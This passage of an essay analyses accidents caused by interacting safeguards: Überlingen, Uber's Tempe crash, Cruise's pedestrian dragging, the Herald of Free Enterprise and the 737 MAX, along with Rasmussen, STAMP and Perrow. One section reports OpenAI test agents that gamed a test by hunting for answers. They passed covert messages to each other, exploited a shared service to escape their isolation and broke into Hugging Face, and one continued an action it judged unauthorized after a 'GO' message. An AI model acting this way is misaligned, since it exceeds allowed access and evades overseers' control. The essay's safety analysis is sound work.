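| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU concluded that it would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The BFU believed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

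Each safeguard depended on an assumption that the other made false. TCAS gives two aircraft complementary instructions, which rely on both crews obeying. The controller's instruction depended on the Boeing staying at its altitude. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but only under several conditions, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust the system less. Both aircraft were descending close together, so the conditions were not met. Investigators found no sign of a TCAS malfunction.

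The decisions that led to the conflict had reasons behind them:

| Local decision | Why it looked acceptable |
|---|---|
| One controller worked while the other rested | Traffic was light at night, and managers had tolerated the practice for years |
| Technicians put the radar in a reduced mode, without its visual collision warning | The work was planned, and the minimum distance between aircraft rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles |
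| Technicians switched off the main telephone system | There was a backup, which turned out to be faulty |
| The Tupolev's crew kept descending | The controller had repeated the instruction, and their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority |
| The Boeing's crew descended | Their training told them to follow TCAS |

A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed flight at a second workstation.

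International rules were unclear about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. Controllers were not supposed to intervene after a pilot reported a TCAS instruction, but this protection depended on the pilot's radio report getting through. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also put air traffic control first.

At Überlingen, the controller should have acted at least a minute earlier, so not every part of the system was sound. But the late instruction could still have prevented the collision, so the accident is strong evidence that two adequate safeguards can cause harm together.

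### Four decisions that relied on one driver

In March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

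Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an "other" object as stationary and a vehicle or bicycle as travelling along its lane. It therefore did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, although its sensors had tracked her across the road.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and moving at 20 m/s, so by the stopping-distance formula, braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, from about 22 m. Stopping in time then required braking at about 8.4 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s².

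Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency. When that second ended, the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The software was not designed to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the system would have worked on the road.

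Four of Uber's decisions mattered here:

- **Discarding the tracking history.** This was presumably meant to stop the software from predicting a bicycle's path with assumptions made for a car.
- **Delaying the brakes.** Uber worried that false alarms would cause sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres.
- **Turning off Volvo's system.** The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands.
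- **Using one operator per car.** The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The first three decisions were tolerable only if the operator was paying attention. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the operator was streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB called this distraction the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of relying on automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

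Uber's software was not a safe component, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The Tempe crash is better evidence about layered safeguards, since several of them depended on the same person. The conflict between the two braking systems was also fixable, and after the crash Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's system on.

### A pull-over after a collision

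In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car also hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet because it misclassified the collision and then pulled over, which was safe only if the classification was right. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but a car should stay still when someone may be under it. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors identified by the engineering consultancy Exponent: the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part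 of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

Part of the problem was again that the system did not keep track of earlier events. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software lost track of the woman after the first car hit her. When it began to pull over, it also did not account for having just run over what was presumably a pedestrian. The paper suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Like the rule about confidential files, this rule needs only one bit of memory, but something has to set that bit correctly after a crash.

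The sources are less independent than the reports on Überlingen and Tempe. General Motors commissioned Exponent's analysis, and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. Cruise says the review covered interviews with 88 employees and contractors and more than 200,000 documents. But Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include both companies and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The technical findings are easier to trust because they describe serious faults in the companies' own product.

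### Departments that used up the same margin

An organization can also remove a safety margin gradually, through decisions in different departments. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). One of his examples was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people.

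The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see them from the bridge and assumed they were closed because nobody had reported a problem. Managers had rejected requests for an indicator light. The ferry's design did not suit the ramp at Zeebrugge, so the crew had filled tanks at the front to lower the bow for loading. The company also wanted prompt departures, which left less time to empty the tanks and check the doors.

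Rasmussen argued that different people had decided on ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, timetables and operation. Each group tried to do its own job well and cheaply, but could not see how much its decisions relied on safety margins that other groups were also using.

Suppose the water at the bow can rise 2.5 m before it reaches the car deck. Lowering the bow uses up 0.8 m of that margin, extra cargo 0.2 m and the wave created by a fast departure 1.6 m. Any two of these leave the deck dry, but all three together flood it if the doors are open. The cargo manager could correctly report that the extra load had been harmless on every previous voyage. The problem is the same as with the agent's $50 budget, except that here several departments use up the margin and nobody tracks the total.

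Rasmussen pictured an organization's working practices as a point that moves inside three boundaries: one beyond which the organization loses too much money, one beyond which the workload is too high, and one beyond which accidents happen. Managers push practices away from the financial boundary and workers push them away from the workload boundary, so practices tend to drift towards the accident boundary. Backup safeguards can hide this drift, because breaking one rule has no visible effect while the other safeguards still work.

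The model explains how people can behave reasonably and still end up in danger, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how close they are to it. The Herald also had local failures, including a missed duty and a captain with no way to check the doors. The official inquiry blamed carelessness throughout the company, so it would be too generous to say that everyone did their job well.

### Leveson's and Perrow's explanations

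Leveson built on Rasmussen's work in a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Designers first state the constraints that keep the system safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then map who or what controls each process, including managers and regulators, and ask how each control action could break a constraint. There are four ways, all of which appear in the cases above:

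| How a control action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody provides it when it is needed | Uber's car did not brake in the second after it detected the emergency |
| Providing it causes harm | Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend after the safe moment had passed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The Tupolev descended below the 35,000 feet that the controller had assigned |

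The next step is to ask why the action made sense to the controller. Often the controller had a wrong model of the process, as in Leveson's example of the false stall. The Zurich controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, and Cruise's software misidentified the type of collision.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* if one event quickly leads to another, with little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to deal with surprises. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are fairly easy to follow. Perrow argued that in a system with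 both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

The accidents Perrow describes start with several small failures, whereas those Leveson describes can happen without any. Perrow thought that extra safety devices often make matters worse by adding interactions, and that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. But Leveson thinks that designers can find most of the dangerous interactions in advance and add constraints to prevent them.

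Überlingen gives some support to both. TCAS was an added safety device and did create a new interaction, but that interaction was foreseeable. Guidance from the US aviation authority already described clearly what crews should do, and the Boeing operator had based its training on it, but there was no single rule for everyone.

Critics of Perrow object that his two properties are hard to measure, which makes it easy to decide after an accident that the system had them. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that few accidents fit the theory and that even Three Mile Island may not. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at another American plant, Davis-Besse, where operators made a similar mistake. Better communication of that event could have prepared the operators at Three Mile Island.

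STAMP has a related weakness, which is that almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control. A successful STAMP analysis of a past accident is therefore weak evidence for the model. A fairer test is whether it finds hazards before they cause harm. The method also takes time, and its results depend on how analysts draw the control structure. *Systems Thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and Accident Analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2014) applied STAMP and two other methods to one train derailment in England. STAMP expressed systems theory most clearly, but the other two methods also captured the wider system, and their presentation of the findings was more concise.

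### AI agents that were meant to work separately

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to find answers to their test. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for each other in an internal service for installing software and used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet.

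OpenAI's account gives understandable reasons for the decisions that made this possible:

| Local decision | Why it looked acceptable |
|---|---|
| Test the models with fewer safeguards than in public products | OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do |
| Give separate agents access to a shared software service | They needed to install software, and the service was meant to spare them direct internet access |
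| Train models to work in teams | Teams can divide up large tasks, using a tool provided for the purpose |
| Resume testing after an outage of the service in early July | Security staff had blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service |

No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck kept trying, found the messages, and built on each other's discoveries. They also influenced each other's judgement. One agent stopped because an action seemed unauthorized, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the messages and refused to take part.

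Information was also split among people. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May. In late June, staff investigating an alert linked it to the messages and advised that the test did not need to stop. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant the messages were.

The components were already unsafe. Cyber Daily quotes OpenAI as saying the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to decline hacking tasks. The monitors OpenAI uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Attempts to get around a task's limits had also become more common during training, which rewarded some of them. Anderson adds that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

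The incident is therefore poor evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe group. It is better evidence that a group can make unsafe agents more dangerous, and that a containment system can fail when its designers assume that agents will not cooperate. Measuring the group's effect would require comparing it with the same agents working without the messages, as in the controlled experiments on groups.

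In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public product could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, but OpenAI ran the test and made the estimate already knowing what had gone wrong.

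METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides an outside check by two METR staff members and a contractor for the nonprofit Redwood Research. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of what happened in training therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

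### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told judged it to have been more likely than those who were not. An investigator who knows that two aircraft collided may similarly underestimate how reasonable it seemed for the second controller to rest.

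Recorded data reduce this problem for some questions, such as when TCAS issued an instruction, because the answer does not depend on anyone's memory. Hindsight can still affect judgements about whether managers should have foreseen the conflict.

Accident reports also cover only cases where something went wrong. If most control centres sometimes left one controller alone at night, investigators would probably find the practice after an accident even if it had little effect on risk. To estimate the effect, they would need to count the uneventful nights with one controller and with two.

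Such counts are rare, and even a large one can be weak evidence of safety. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. If none of those trips had killed anyone and all had used the same system under the same conditions, a tester could have been 95% confident only that fewer than one trip in about 17,000 would be fatal, and a rate near that limit would be terrible for a car. The software also kept changing, so the earlier trips were even weaker evidence about the version that crashed.

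### Why airliners are so safe

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that a complex system made of separate parts can be safe. Different companies make an airliner's engines, computers and landing gear, and airlines fly it through airspace that other organizations control. Yet the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024). Perrow classed aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, so his theory does not explain this improvement well.

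Aviation safety checks cover the whole aircraft as well as its separate parts. A manufacturer can get a piece of equipment approved, but installing it in a particular type of aircraft requires another approval. Engineers also start their safety assessment with the functions of the whole aircraft, such as slowing down on the runway. They ask what would happen if a function failed or operated at the wrong moment, and work out what each part must do to prevent that. Later, they look for events that could disable several parts at once, such as a burst tyre that cuts two hydraulic pipes. Large airliners must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and regulators usually expect any catastrophic combination of failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

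The review continues after an aircraft enters service. Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, then clarified its rules. The new rule settled which instruction had priority, without requiring a more reliable controller or a better TCAS computer.

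This record shows that people can build very safe systems from separately developed parts when someone is responsible for the interactions. It doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the review, because airlines also benefit from highly trained crews, designs that change slowly and decades of experience with similar aircraft.

System-level review can also fail, as it did before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted push. Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly while the crew dealt with several alarms at once.
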